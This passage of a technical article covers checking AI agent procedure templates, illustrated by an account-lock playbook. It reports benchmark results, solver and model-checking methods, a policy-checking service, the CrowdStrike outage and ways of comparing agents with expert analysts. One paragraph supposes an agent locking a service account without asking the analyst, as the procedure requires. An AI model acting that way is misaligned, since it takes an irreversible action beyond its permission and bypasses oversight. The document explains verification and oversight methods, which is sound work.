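|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.4% | 86.4% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.6% | 85.6% | 88.8% |
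| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 81.6% | 81.6% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.2% | 86.4% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.6% | 68.8% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8% | 75.2% | 48.8% |

The difference between the first two columns comes from how the procedure is written. The compiled text raised the scores of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4o-mini by about 15 points each and did not significantly lower any model's score. It also adds instructions for carrying out each check, but these don't fully explain the gain. When the researchers appended the same instructions to the official text, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached only 76.8%. Organising the conditions, checks and evidence around each request seems to have mattered more.

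DeepSeek-V4-Flash did about as well when the researchers wrote the compiled content as prose (88.0%) as when they wrote it as code. Rewriting the official text as code, without changing its content, raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 14.4 points but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 12.8.

The runtime's effect, shown by the difference between the last two columns, depended on the model. On banking tasks alone, the stronger models' gains were too small to be convincing. Across all seven domains, DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 58 tasks with the runtime that it had failed with the compiled text, and failed 19 that it had passed. Qwen3.7-Plus gained 75 tasks and lost 31, while Qwen2.5-7B gained 59 and lost 237.

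Nearly all of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's improvement came from refusing requests that didn't meet the conditions. In banking, it correctly refused 68.6% of these requests with the official text, 93.0% with the compiled text and all 86 with the runtime. Its success on requests it should have carried out barely changed. This is encouraging for templates like the account lock, where the worst mistake may be an action the agent should not have taken.

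Hiding the rest of the program accounted for only part of the runtime's benefit. When the runtime put the current step first but left the whole program visible below it, DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 91.0% of tasks across the seven domains, compared with 88.2% with the compiled text alone and 92.9% with the full runtime.

The weaker models could usually identify their place in the program when asked, but they didn't use that information while working. GPT-4o-mini often kept making checks after completing the request. In 19 of its 64 failures with the runtime, it reached the right final state without breaking a rule and failed only because its calls didn't match the expected sequence. Even if those runs counted as successes, it would have scored 11 points lower with the runtime than with the compiled text alone.

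The study's compiler starts from machine-readable constraints already in SOPBench, so an engineer would still have to translate the analyst's English into that form. The researchers also left out nine tasks that no earlier model had passed, at least two of which had simulator faults. If all nine count as failures, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's best score falls from 92.8% to 86.6%. The surrounding software can also affect scores more than either change. Qwen2.5-7B scored about 5% on the official SOPBench leaderboard but 65.6% in this study with the same official text.

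The runtime records departures from the program but doesn't prevent them, so an agent could still lock a service account without asking. Yu, Yin and colleagues therefore recommend that the tools themselves block forbidden calls for irreversible actions.

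## Checking a template's logic before it runs

Blocking forbidden calls only works if the template specifies which calls are forbidden. The engineer's first two rules for the account lock leave some cases unclear, and the engineer can find them without running anything.

Rule 1 locks an account if the country and device are new and there is no travel record, and rule 2 refers service accounts to the analyst. Together they use four yes-or-no conditions, which make 16 combinations.

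| Login | Combinations | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Service account that meets rule 1 | 1 | Lock the account, and ask the analyst |
| Any other service account | 7 | Ask the analyst |
| Personal account that meets rule 1 | 1 | Lock the account |
| Any other personal account | 7 | None |

The rules cover nine combinations, leave seven without an instruction, and contradict each other on one. The contradiction arises when, for example, the backup program moves to a data centre abroad, because nothing gives rule 2 the priority the analyst intended. Four of the seven gaps are logins from a familiar country, where doing nothing is presumably right. The other three include the case of an employee on a trip listed in the travel system. The analyst would close that alert, but no rule does, so it stays open.

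### Letting a solver search

A *solver* can find these cases automatically. It is a program that takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. Let $c$ stand for a new country, $d$ for a new device, $t$ for a travel record and $s$ for a service account. With $\land$ for "and" and $\neg$ for "not", rule 1 applies when $c \land d \land \neg t$ is true, and rule 2 when $s$ is true. The engineer gives the solver two formulas:

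$$\text{Gap: } \neg(c \land d \land \neg t) \land \neg s$$

$$\text{Conflict: } (c \land d \land \neg t) \land s$$

For the conflict, the solver returns the only answer, a service account with a new country, a new device and no travel record. For the gap, it returns one of the seven answers. A short script can exclude each answer and rerun the solver until none remain. If the engineer then limits rule 1 to personal accounts and adds a third rule that closes every remaining alert, neither search finds anything. This proves that the rules give exactly one instruction in all 16 cases. The rules still lock out the payroll clerk, because none of the four conditions concerns salaries.

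For four conditions, a table works as well as a solver, but solvers are more useful when a rule contains numbers. If a shop automatically refunds amounts under $50 and sends amounts over $50 to a supervisor, neither rule covers a refund of exactly $50. Nobody can list every amount in a table, but a solver that handles arithmetic will immediately find this gap. Such programs are called satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, and a widely used one is Z3.

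In 1982, Motoi Suwa, Carlisle Scott and Edward Shortliffe described a program that made similar checks on the rules of ONCOCIN, a Stanford expert system that advised doctors on cancer treatment. It tabulated the combinations of conditions and looked for conflicting rules, duplicate rules, rules that a broader rule made unnecessary, and combinations with no rule. Some combinations never occur, so a missing rule isn't always a mistake, and an expert still has to read the program's list.

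### Whether a playbook can get stuck

A playbook has an order of steps as well as conditions, so it can fail in other ways. In the 1990s, the Dutch computer scientist Wil van der Aalst defined a *sound* workflow as one that meets three requirements.

- From every state the workflow can get into, it can still reach the end.
- When it reaches the end, no branch is still running.
- Every step can happen in at least one run.

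Suppose the account-lock playbook looks up the device and the travel record at the same time, then waits for both results before deciding. The engineer later adds a shortcut: if the device is familiar, the playbook closes the alert and stops the device branch. The travel branch then waits forever for the device result. The alert looks closed, so the security team may not notice until thousands of unfinished cases slow the system down. A soundness checker would find the problem by listing every state the playbook can reach, including the one in which the alert is closed and the travel branch is still waiting.

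Such a checker usually ignores the data and treats every way out of a branch as possible. It would therefore accept the loop that closes mail sessions while any remain open, because the playbook can leave the loop after each pass. But if the mail server fails to carry out the command, the loop never ends. Soundness means only that a playbook can finish, not that it will. The engineer could limit the loop to five attempts and then have the playbook alert the analyst.

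Researchers are beginning to check language-model agents this way too. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) lists *Agentproof*, a study of how to verify agents' workflow graphs without running them.

### What an agent chooses, given its beliefs

A *model checker* goes through every possible run of a program and tests whether a stated property holds in all of them. For a program that acts in the world, this seems to require a model of the world, which nobody can build completely. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, avoid the problem by checking the agent's choices against its beliefs. Normally, a safety property has the form

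$$\Box \neg \text{bad}$$

which means that nothing bad ever happens. They replace it with

$$\Box\, B\, \neg \text{bad}$$

which means that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening. They argue that the most important thing to establish is that an agent never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe. This also helps to show whether it would decide as a human operator would, given the same information.

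In one example, Dennis and colleagues checked a robot that searches a grid of nine squares for an earthquake survivor. Whenever the robot requests sensor data, the checker tries both the case where the robot sees a person and the case where it doesn't. They proved that the robot believes it can leave only if it believes that it has found someone or that the area is empty, and that if it never sees anyone, it will eventually believe it has visited every square.

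Dennis and colleagues had to assume that the robot's sensors and motors work correctly and that the survivor stays still to prove that the robot will find the survivor. Without the last assumption the proof fails, because the robot and survivor could keep missing each other. A second robot lifts rubble until its sensors report that the survivor is clear. The researchers could prove that this robot would form the intention to free the survivor, but not that it would ever believe the survivor was free.

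The same approach works for the version of the account lock in which a workflow engine runs the steps and a language model only reads the chat. The checker treats the model's answer as an input that could be "yes", "no" or "unclear". This expands the decision table for logins from a new country from 16 cases to $16 \times 3 = 48$. The checker can try them all to prove that the engine never locks an account classified as a service account, whatever the model answers.

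If the company directory lists the backup program as an employee, the engine will still lock its account, and the proof will still be correct. A proof that no service account ever gets locked must also assume that the directory is right, which someone can check separately. The method is much harder to apply to an agent that chooses every step itself, because a language model lacks the explicit plans that a checker can step through in Dennis and colleagues' agents.

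### What the executor has permission to do

An access policy specifies which requests a system allows, such as which accounts the executor may lock. A solver can compare two versions of a policy by searching for a request $r$ that the new one allows and the old one refused:

$$\text{New}(r) \land \neg\,\text{Old}(r)$$

Suppose the old policy stopped the executor from locking any account that had the label "service" or a name beginning with "svc-". The engineer simplifies it to check only the label. The solver finds that the new policy would allow a request to lock "svc-backup", an account with no label. Tests that used only labelled accounts would miss this difference.

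Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has used a tool called Zelkova for this kind of analysis since the late 2010s. Zelkova's results cover every request the policy language can describe. But most access policies apply to each request separately, so they can't require the executor to ask the analyst first unless another program records the approval and attaches it to the request.

### Translating prose into logic

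These methods all start from formulas, but most templates start as prose. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) explains that the need to write detailed formal specifications by hand long limited the use of formal methods, and that language models have made it practical to automate this work. *NOMOS* (2026) describes several systems that translate policies for agents into logical rules or code. To check the translation, one system has a person review the rules and also compares them with the clauses of the source document. Another rewrites its code until it passes tests derived from examples that a language model wrote.

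The translation needs its own checks because a solver works only with the formula it receives. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) shows that reversing "greater than" to "less than" can leave the solver's verdict unchanged. For example, a company might require a supervisor to approve refunds above $500, and a model might translate this as refunds below $500. The solver would report that both versions are satisfiable, meaning that some refund fits each one, so the verdict alone wouldn't reveal the mistake.

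Published accuracy figures may also come from unusually clear text. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) translates requirements into a logic for the order of events, and reaches 96.4% and 100% accuracy on two strictly filtered sets of examples. But its developers removed 48.43% of the benchmark data after finding ambiguities and inconsistencies, whereas a company has to encode the unclear parts of its handbook too. On driving law, the main obstacle was vocabulary, meaning the basic facts that a formula has to name before it can express a rule.

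One way to check a translation into logic without a known right answer is to translate it back into English and then into logic again, and test whether the two logical versions are equivalent. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett do this with a formal tool in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, and treat agreement as evidence that the translation is faithful. Agreement isn't conclusive, because if the first step turns "above $500" into "below $500" and the later steps are accurate, the two versions will still agree.

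### Comparing two translations

Two translations made separately from the same text are less likely to share a mistake. This was also the reason for having two programmers implement the same rule and comparing their results on a month of logins. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver to make the comparison, so that it covers every short sequence of actions, not just the recorded ones.

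The system produces test cases for agents from a manual and a list of tools. A language model first writes a request based on part of the manual, then translates that part in two ways. One translation is a set of checks on the agent's trace, such as which calls must appear and in what order. The other, called a world model, lists what must be true before each call and what the call changes. The Z3 solver then searches for a sequence of up to 16 calls that passes all the checks but breaks a precondition in the world model.

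In one example, an employee requests a monitor that is in stock. The first set of checks required the agent to look up the inventory and assign a warehouse worker to fetch the monitor, but didn't specify which had to happen first. The world model allowed the assignment only after the lookup. Z3 found the sequence in which the agent assigns the worker first, and the system added the missing check that the lookup comes before the assignment.

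A language model selects which translation to repair. If several requests based on the same text produce similar conflicts, it examines the world model first, since one missing precondition could explain them all. Ordinary code applies the repair and Z3 searches again, for up to five rounds. A second search finds checks that may be too strict. For each check, Z3 looks for a sequence that the world model allows and that fails only that check.

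The format of the checks also exposes an ambiguity that is easy to miss in English. "Ask the analyst before locking a service account" could mean that any lock must come after a question, or that the agent must ask and then lock. If the analyst replies that the alert is harmless and the agent leaves the account open, the agent passes a check for the first meaning but fails one for the second. Anand and colleagues' system has a separate form for each meaning.

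The system generated 703 test cases in six domains, and 285 made it into the final benchmark. It kept 57 of 80 in airline customer service, but only 43 of 164 in cabin safety, which had a 16,644-word manual and 148 tools. Anand and colleagues inspected every case that passed the automatic checks, removed a few with other faults, and found none in which both translations contained the same error. That is encouraging, but GPT-5.4 wrote both translations, so a misleading phrase could still cause the same error in both. They didn't review the unresolved conflicts, and they acknowledge that the system could miss inconsistencies that appear only in longer sequences.

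They also ran six models on the finished tests. In 76% of the 10,895 failed checks, the agent had left out a necessary call or made it with the wrong details.

### A commercial policy checker

AWS sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which translates a company's policy document into logical rules and tests a chatbot's answers against them. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how it works. A language model turns each passage of the document into variables and rules. Other software merges the results and warns about contradictory rules, unused variables and unconnected groups of rules. Experts can then read the rules in structured English and correct them. When the chatbot gives an answer, three language models translate it separately. By default, a solver's verdict counts only if all three translations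 agree.

The developers illustrate this with a park that charges $37.50 in the low season. A visitor over 65 with $35.40 asks the chatbot whether that is enough, and it says no. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee and 10% tax, so the price is $35.75. But the park also sells credit at 60 cents per dollar. Using credit reduces the discount to 25%, which raises the price before tax to $38.125. If the visitor covers $15 of this with credit that cost $9, the total with tax is about $35.34. The solver found this combination, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, both since replaced, accepted the chatbot's answer.

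AWS's claim about the service's accuracy needs some care. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the 99%. An and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS, report a similar number for what they call soundness:

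$$\text{soundness} = 1 - \frac{\text{wrong approvals}}{\text{all decisions}}$$

These are some of their results on 1,689 answers, of which 1,131 followed from the policy and 558 did not.

| Checker | Correct answers approved | Wrong approvals | Soundness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS service, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 42.4% |
| AWS service, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 50.2% |
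| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 67.0% |

With three translations, the service approved only 15% of the correct answers. Soundness doesn't reflect this, since a checker that rejected everything would have a soundness of 100%. It also doesn't indicate how far to trust an approval, because it counts rejections as well. Of the 179 answers the service approved, 10 were wrong, or about one in 18.

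An and colleagues chose this balance for companies where a wrong approval is much more harmful than an unnecessary rejection. That may be reasonable for a chatbot that advises on refunds. If a security team used such a checker for account locks and got similar results, it would have to send most legitimate locks to the analyst.

The policy also has to include the relevant facts. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim permission to submit homework late. The service might find the claim valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine. Similarly, a rule that accepts a colleague's chat message as proof of travel would accept one from a thief using the colleague's account, unless the rules include a condition about who really sent it.

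AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes a feature, added in June 2026, that automatically revises a policy until it passes the customer's tests. This could save a lot of work, but if the customer didn't think to test for a fake note, the policy will still accept one. AWS advises elsewhere that automated reasoning "isn't suitable for subjective decisions that require human judgment".

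### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

A checker's information about the executor can also be wrong. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals around the world.

CrowdStrike's sensor is software that watches each computer for signs of an attack. CrowdStrike describes a "template type" as a pre-made form, written in code, with a fixed set of fields. Its analysts fill in the form to describe a behaviour that the sensor should detect or prevent. A program called the Content Validator checks the completed forms. The company can then send them to customers quickly, without changing the sensor's code. The Content Interpreter, a program on the customer's computer, compares each field with what is happening there.

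CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a template type that the company introduced that February to detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. The number of fields in this template type differed between parts of the system.

| Part of the system | Number of fields |
|---|---|
| Definition of the template type | 21 |
| Content Validator, which used that definition | 21 |
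| Values that the sensor supplied to the Content Interpreter | 20 |

The missing value did no harm for months because every completed form had a wildcard in field 21. A wildcard matches anything, so the interpreter never had to read that value. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard there too. CrowdStrike also ran a stress test on several operating systems, but it used a form designed to match any value.

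On 19 July, the company released two new forms, one of which required a specific value in field 21. The validator accepted them. When the interpreter tried to read a 21st value, it read memory past the end of a list of 20. The sensor runs partly inside the core of Windows, where such an error can crash the whole computer.

The validator correctly reported that the forms matched the definition, but the definition didn't match the sensor, so no check against that definition could have revealed the problem. A solver that proves an account-lock template consistent has the same limitation, because it works from the engineer's description of the workflow engine. Dennis and colleagues reduce this risk by running their checker on the agent's actual program, which is slower than checking a simplified model.

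To address the mismatch, CrowdStrike changed its build software to compare the number of fields with the number of values, and its tests now use a specific value in every field. The interpreter now checks the length of the list before reading from it, so a similar mistake in a definition should no longer crash the computer. The company also now tests every new form, instead of only the first, and releases forms to customers in stages.

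The account-lock rules contain a similar assumption, that each condition is either true or false. If the travel system is down, the workflow engine may treat the missing answer as "no travel record" and lock out every traveller with a new device. The engineer can add "no answer" as a third value for each condition, which makes $3^4 = 81$ combinations, still very few for a solver. But the engineer also has to know what the engine does when an answer is missing, and the surest way to find out is to disconnect a test copy of the engine from the travel system and send it a login.

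## Comparing the template's decisions with the expert's

A solver can prove that the account-lock rules give exactly one instruction for every login, but it can't check whether the analyst would have given the same one. The rules are consistent even though they lock out the payroll clerk. To find such cases, the engineer has to compare the template's decisions with the analyst's, and there are three common ways to do this.

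| Comparison | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | The template decides past cases, and the engineer compares its decisions with the recorded ones | Facts missing from the records, and mistakes people made at the time |
| Shadow mode | The template decides live cases, but nothing carries out its decisions | Events too rare to occur during the trial, and the effects of acting |
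| Blind review | Experts rate decisions without knowing whether a person or a machine made them | Facts missing from the case summaries |

### Replaying past cases

A program can replay a year of old alerts through a template in minutes. *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used replay at a large Chinese delivery company, where auditors approve or reject appeals about who is liable for a damaged parcel. Software recorded how two expert auditors worked, and a language model turned the recordings into rules. The researchers then ran the rules on past cases, grouped the wrong decisions by cause, corrected the rules and ran them on the same cases again.

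In one round, accuracy fell from 90% to 70%. The company's system showed each parcel's current liability code, and that code might have changed during the review the researchers were replaying. The account lock could have the same problem. If employees often enter their trips in the travel system after they get home, a replay a month later will include travel records that didn't exist when the analyst looked. The template will then seem more accurate than it would be on live alerts. The engineer therefore needs the data as it stood when each decision was made.

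Replay is also good at catching changes that make a template worse. When a practitioner at the delivery company replaced the 62 rules with a decision tree of four, accuracy fell to 66.8%, below that of a language model with no rules.

The score depends heavily on which cases the engineer replays, though. The researchers converted the rules into ordinary code, which scored 79.6% on 993 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43.8% without any rules. On 139 other cases from the same company, the code scored 74.1% and the model 82.7%.

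### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the template receives live data at the moment it would have to decide, so it can't use a travel record that arrives later. Hospitals call this a silent trial. *The silent trial* describes one for a model that predicts which infants have a blocked kidney. Doctors didn't see the predictions, which therefore couldn't influence treatment.

During development, the model had an AUC of 0.90, meaning it would score an infant with a blockage higher than an infant without one 90% of the time. In the silent trial, the AUC fell to 0.50, which is no better than chance. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was blocked, and the image format had changed. After the researchers corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of live cases.

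Shadow mode can reveal a fault on the first day. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) tested a monitor that looks for signs of fabricated text in an AI agent's output. One of its rules flagged repeated phrases, and on the first day it raised a false alarm about star ratings, which about ten sources repeat for good reason. The rule was fixed that day, and the monitor raised no alarms for the next 26 days. This is good evidence about false alarms but not about missed fabrications, because a monitor that missed every fabrication would also have raised no alarms.

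Shadow mode doesn't carry out locks, so it can't show that a lock leaves mail sessions open. The engineer also has to hide the template's decisions from the analyst, because they might influence the analyst's own. Organisations have to work out such details for themselves. Even in healthcare, there are no formal guidelines for silent trials, according to *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*.

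### When 98% agreement is a poor result

Suppose the engineer replays 1,000 alerts. The analyst locked 20 accounts and the template locks 20, but only 10 of them are the same.

| | Template locks | Template leaves open | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst locked | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Analyst left open | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The template and the analyst agree on 980 alerts, or 98%, but a template that never locked an account would agree with the analyst just as often. This template misses half the accounts the analyst locked, and half the accounts it does lock are ones the analyst would not have locked.

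Cohen's kappa, which the American psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, allows for agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement. $p_e$ is the agreement to expect if the analyst and the template each locked as many accounts as they did but chose them independently. Both would then lock the same account in 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of cases, and both would leave it open in 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604. Together these make 0.9608, so

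$$\kappa = \frac{0.98 - 0.9608}{1 - 0.9608} = 0.49$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The template that never locks anything has a kappa of 0. If the analyst and the template each locked half of the accounts, 98% agreement would give a kappa of 0.96.

The same thing happens with real data. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), law students checked the files of 188 debt cases against seven legal requirements. They agreed 92% of the time on whether the file supported the balance owed when the lender wrote off the debt, with a kappa of 0.50. On a requirement about the date of the last payment, they agreed less often (88%), but kappa was higher (0.60).

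Zha and colleagues' rules scored 79.6%, but approving every appeal would have scored 74.6%, because the auditors approved most of them. The published figures imply that the rules failed to reject about 150 of the roughly 250 appeals that the auditors rejected, and that kappa was a little under 0.4.

On the common scale that Worledge and colleagues use, a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 counts as "moderate" agreement, and even a template that misses half the needed locks would qualify. Kappa also weights a missed thief and a wrongful lock equally, so the engineer should report the number of each alongside it.

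### What a clean record proves

A template may also get through a trial without any failures. If each case has a probability $p$ of failure, independently of the others, the chance of $n$ cases without one is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

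| Cases without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 26 | 10.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The monitor's 26 quiet days are therefore compatible with false alarms on up to about 11% of days, or three a month. Zha and colleagues use a version of the formula to calculate that they need 30 cases for a 95% chance of seeing an error that affects a tenth of cases. Most of their rounds used 10 to 20, and they acknowledge that these could miss rare errors.

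A template's miss rate should be calculated only from the cases it could have missed, but it is easy to count every case by mistake. If 1,000 alerts include 20 stolen accounts and the template locks all 20, it has had only 20 chances to miss one. The upper bound on its miss rate, at 95% confidence, is therefore 14%, not the 0.3% that counting all 1,000 alerts would give.

The bound also fails if the cases aren't independent. If 400 of the alerts come from one server that an engineer moved abroad, they are closer to one test than to 400. The template's record applies only to the conditions that produced it. A new travel system or a new way of stealing passwords may make it irrelevant, and a change to the template restarts the count. The monitor's 26 days all came after its fix. Before looking at the data, the researchers had also set the rules for excluding days, so they could not pick a favourable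 period.

Rare, severe events are the hardest to cover. After 3,000 clean alerts, the bound is 0.1%, but those alerts may not include any logins by the payroll clerk from abroad on payroll day. The bound also counts every failure equally, regardless of harm. For cases like the clerk's, the engineer can't wait for evidence to accumulate and has to write a test from what the analyst described in the interview.

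### MYCIN and nine human prescribers

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) is still a good model of blind review. MYCIN was a Stanford program that recommended antibiotics. An earlier study of its advice on blood infections was hard to interpret because the specialists who reviewed it knew which advice came from the program and disagreed about the best treatment. Yu and colleagues therefore hid the source of each recommendation and included human prescribers for comparison.

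A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records, including at least one each of the tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial forms. The researchers summarised each case up to the point of treatment and ran MYCIN on the summaries. Five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student prescribed from the same summaries, with no time limit. The tenth prescription for each case was the treatment the patient had received.

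Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then judged the 100 prescriptions. The researchers put the prescriptions in random order and a standard format, and did not tell the evaluators that one prescriber was a computer program. For each case, the evaluators wrote their own recommendation, then rated each prescription as equivalent to theirs, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable.

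| Prescriber | Ratings of equivalent or acceptable (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most evaluators (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
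| Specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The evaluators accepted 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions and slightly fewer of the best-rated specialist's. Without the human prescribers for comparison, MYCIN's result would have looked like a failure. The two differed by only two ratings out of 80, so the study is good evidence that MYCIN did about as well as the specialists, but not that it did better.

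The last column is a check against what each patient turned out to have, and it doesn't match the ratings well. Specialist 5 never missed a treatable infection but had the lowest rating of the five specialists. Evaluators also judged other things, such as whether a prescription used too many drugs. The doctors who treated the patients didn't miss any treatable infections either, but they prescribed more antibiotics than necessary in six of the ten cases.

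The evaluators disagreed with each other too. In one case, four prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN had, and the other four wanted a second drug and rejected MYCIN's choice. The study used only ten cases, and Yu and colleagues had chosen difficult ones, which probably made such splits more common. The evaluators also knew only what was in the summaries. If a summary of the payroll clerk's login left out the chat message, an evaluator might well prefer the template's lock to the analyst's decision.

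Researchers still use this design. In *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, ten clinicians each reviewed 80 patient visits, with either suggestions from one of two AI models or the decisions clinicians had actually made. The reviewers marked every item they disagreed with and anything missing.

Blinding can fail if the evaluators recognise a machine's style. *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China* tested for this by asking senior radiologists whether each set of diagnostic materials came from an AI system or a junior colleague. The radiologists were right in 27% of cases, wrong in 25% and unsure in the rest, so they apparently couldn't tell the two apart.

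### Agents and analysts on the same cases

Recent comparisons of AI agents with human analysts fall short of this design, but they use real work. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, built an AI assistant for the security team of a large university. The assistant investigated alerts and drafted verdicts, and analysts filed the final ones. The results below cover 108 alerts from April to July 2026.

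| Assistant's draft | Analyst: benign | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 |

The template and the expert agreed on 72 alerts (67%), giving a kappa of 0.50 across the three verdicts. Their 98% agreement on account locks gives about the same kappa.

Of the 26 alerts that the assistant found uncertain and the analysts closed as benign, 15 involved a service that makes a program on someone's own computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students at the university often set these up, but none of the assistant's tools contained that information. In another seven cases, the assistant labelled the alert malicious in its draft and the analyst judged it benign. Banstola and colleagues considered one of these a clear error, because the assistant had treated malware mentioned in the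 alert's reference notes as if it were on the computer. They considered the other six matters of judgement.

The top row could hide a missed attack, even though it looks perfect. The analysts chose which alerts to give the assistant and read its draft before deciding. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) points out that a closed alert may get no further review, so if the analyst and the assistant were both wrong, the mistake might go unnoticed.

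In *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery*, Palma, Kim and colleagues at Meta (2026) had a better standard, because experts there decided which of 397 difficult advertising accounts had been hijacked. The researchers compared those decisions with the verdicts of trained human reviewers, an AI agent, and a system in which the agent gathered the evidence and learned rules made the decision.

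| | Hijacked accounts caught | Flagged accounts that were hijacked |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 52% | 51% |
| Agent alone | 92% | 25% |
| Agent with learned rules | 66% | 45% |

The reviewers agreed with the experts 84% of the time but caught only about half the hijacked accounts. Flagging no accounts would have matched the experts 85% to 87% of the time (the paper gives the number of hijacked accounts as both 60 and 50). The learned rules removed 97 of the agent's 138 false alarms, but also removed 13 correct alarms. On a measure that combines false alarms and missed hijackings, the system with learned rules and the human reviewers scored too closely to say which was better. Unlike the reviewers, the system had learned from the experts' own labels.

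*SIR-Bench* (2026) offers a much weaker comparison with people. In a test of 794 cases, a security agent recognised 97.1% of the real attacks and dismissed 73.4% of the false alarms. The paper cites a detection rate of 85% to 90% for analysts, but that range comes from general operational data, not the same cases. Real attacks also made up 60% of the test. At the same rates, an agent given 1,000 alerts with only 20 real attacks would catch about 19 of them but also flag about 260 harmless alerts.

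Many comparisons have the same problem as the university study. The person sees the machine's answer before deciding. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 online consultations in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from an AI system's list 84.2% of the time. Because they could see the list, this figure doesn't show how often they would have reached the same diagnosis alone. The auditors at the delivery company also saw the software's answer first, and Zha and colleagues warn that this may have inflated their accuracy figures.

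Once people and an agent work together, an organisation no longer observes how either would do alone. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) proposes repeating a random sample of tasks, with some given to a person alone and some to the agent alone. In the paper's clinical data, clinicians with AI help did better than clinicians without it, but not better than the model alone.

### When the expert is wrong

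All these comparisons use people's decisions as the standard, and those decisions can be wrong. Worledge and colleagues studied 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had ruled for the creditor, usually without hearing from the debtor. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount. A template that reproduced every ruling would have repeated these errors, so the researchers had three law students check each case and used the majority's decision as the standard. The students took 14 minutes per case on average, while the court's attorneys take about four.

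A new answer key can also contain mistakes. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents know when to stop an analysis. Three experts reviewed a sample of decisions without seeing the official answers. Most of them disagreed with the official answer in 4 of the 20 cases where it was to go ahead, and in 1 of the 40 where it was to stop.

Experts also decide the same case differently at different times. The engineer can measure this by putting some old alerts back in the analyst's queue with the names changed. Suppose that for one kind of login the analyst locks the account 80% of the time, with no pattern to the exceptions. Two of the analyst's decisions on the same login will then agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A template that always locks the account will match the analyst's decision 80% of the time, which is more often than the analyst's own decisions match each other. Adding more rules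 to explain the other 20% would be a mistake.

A customer-service agent might take a different route from the employee in the record and solve the problem just as well. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) therefore also measured how often employees accepted the agent's proposed action. This gives credit for good alternatives, but the employee again sees the agent's answer first.

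### Outcomes nobody saw

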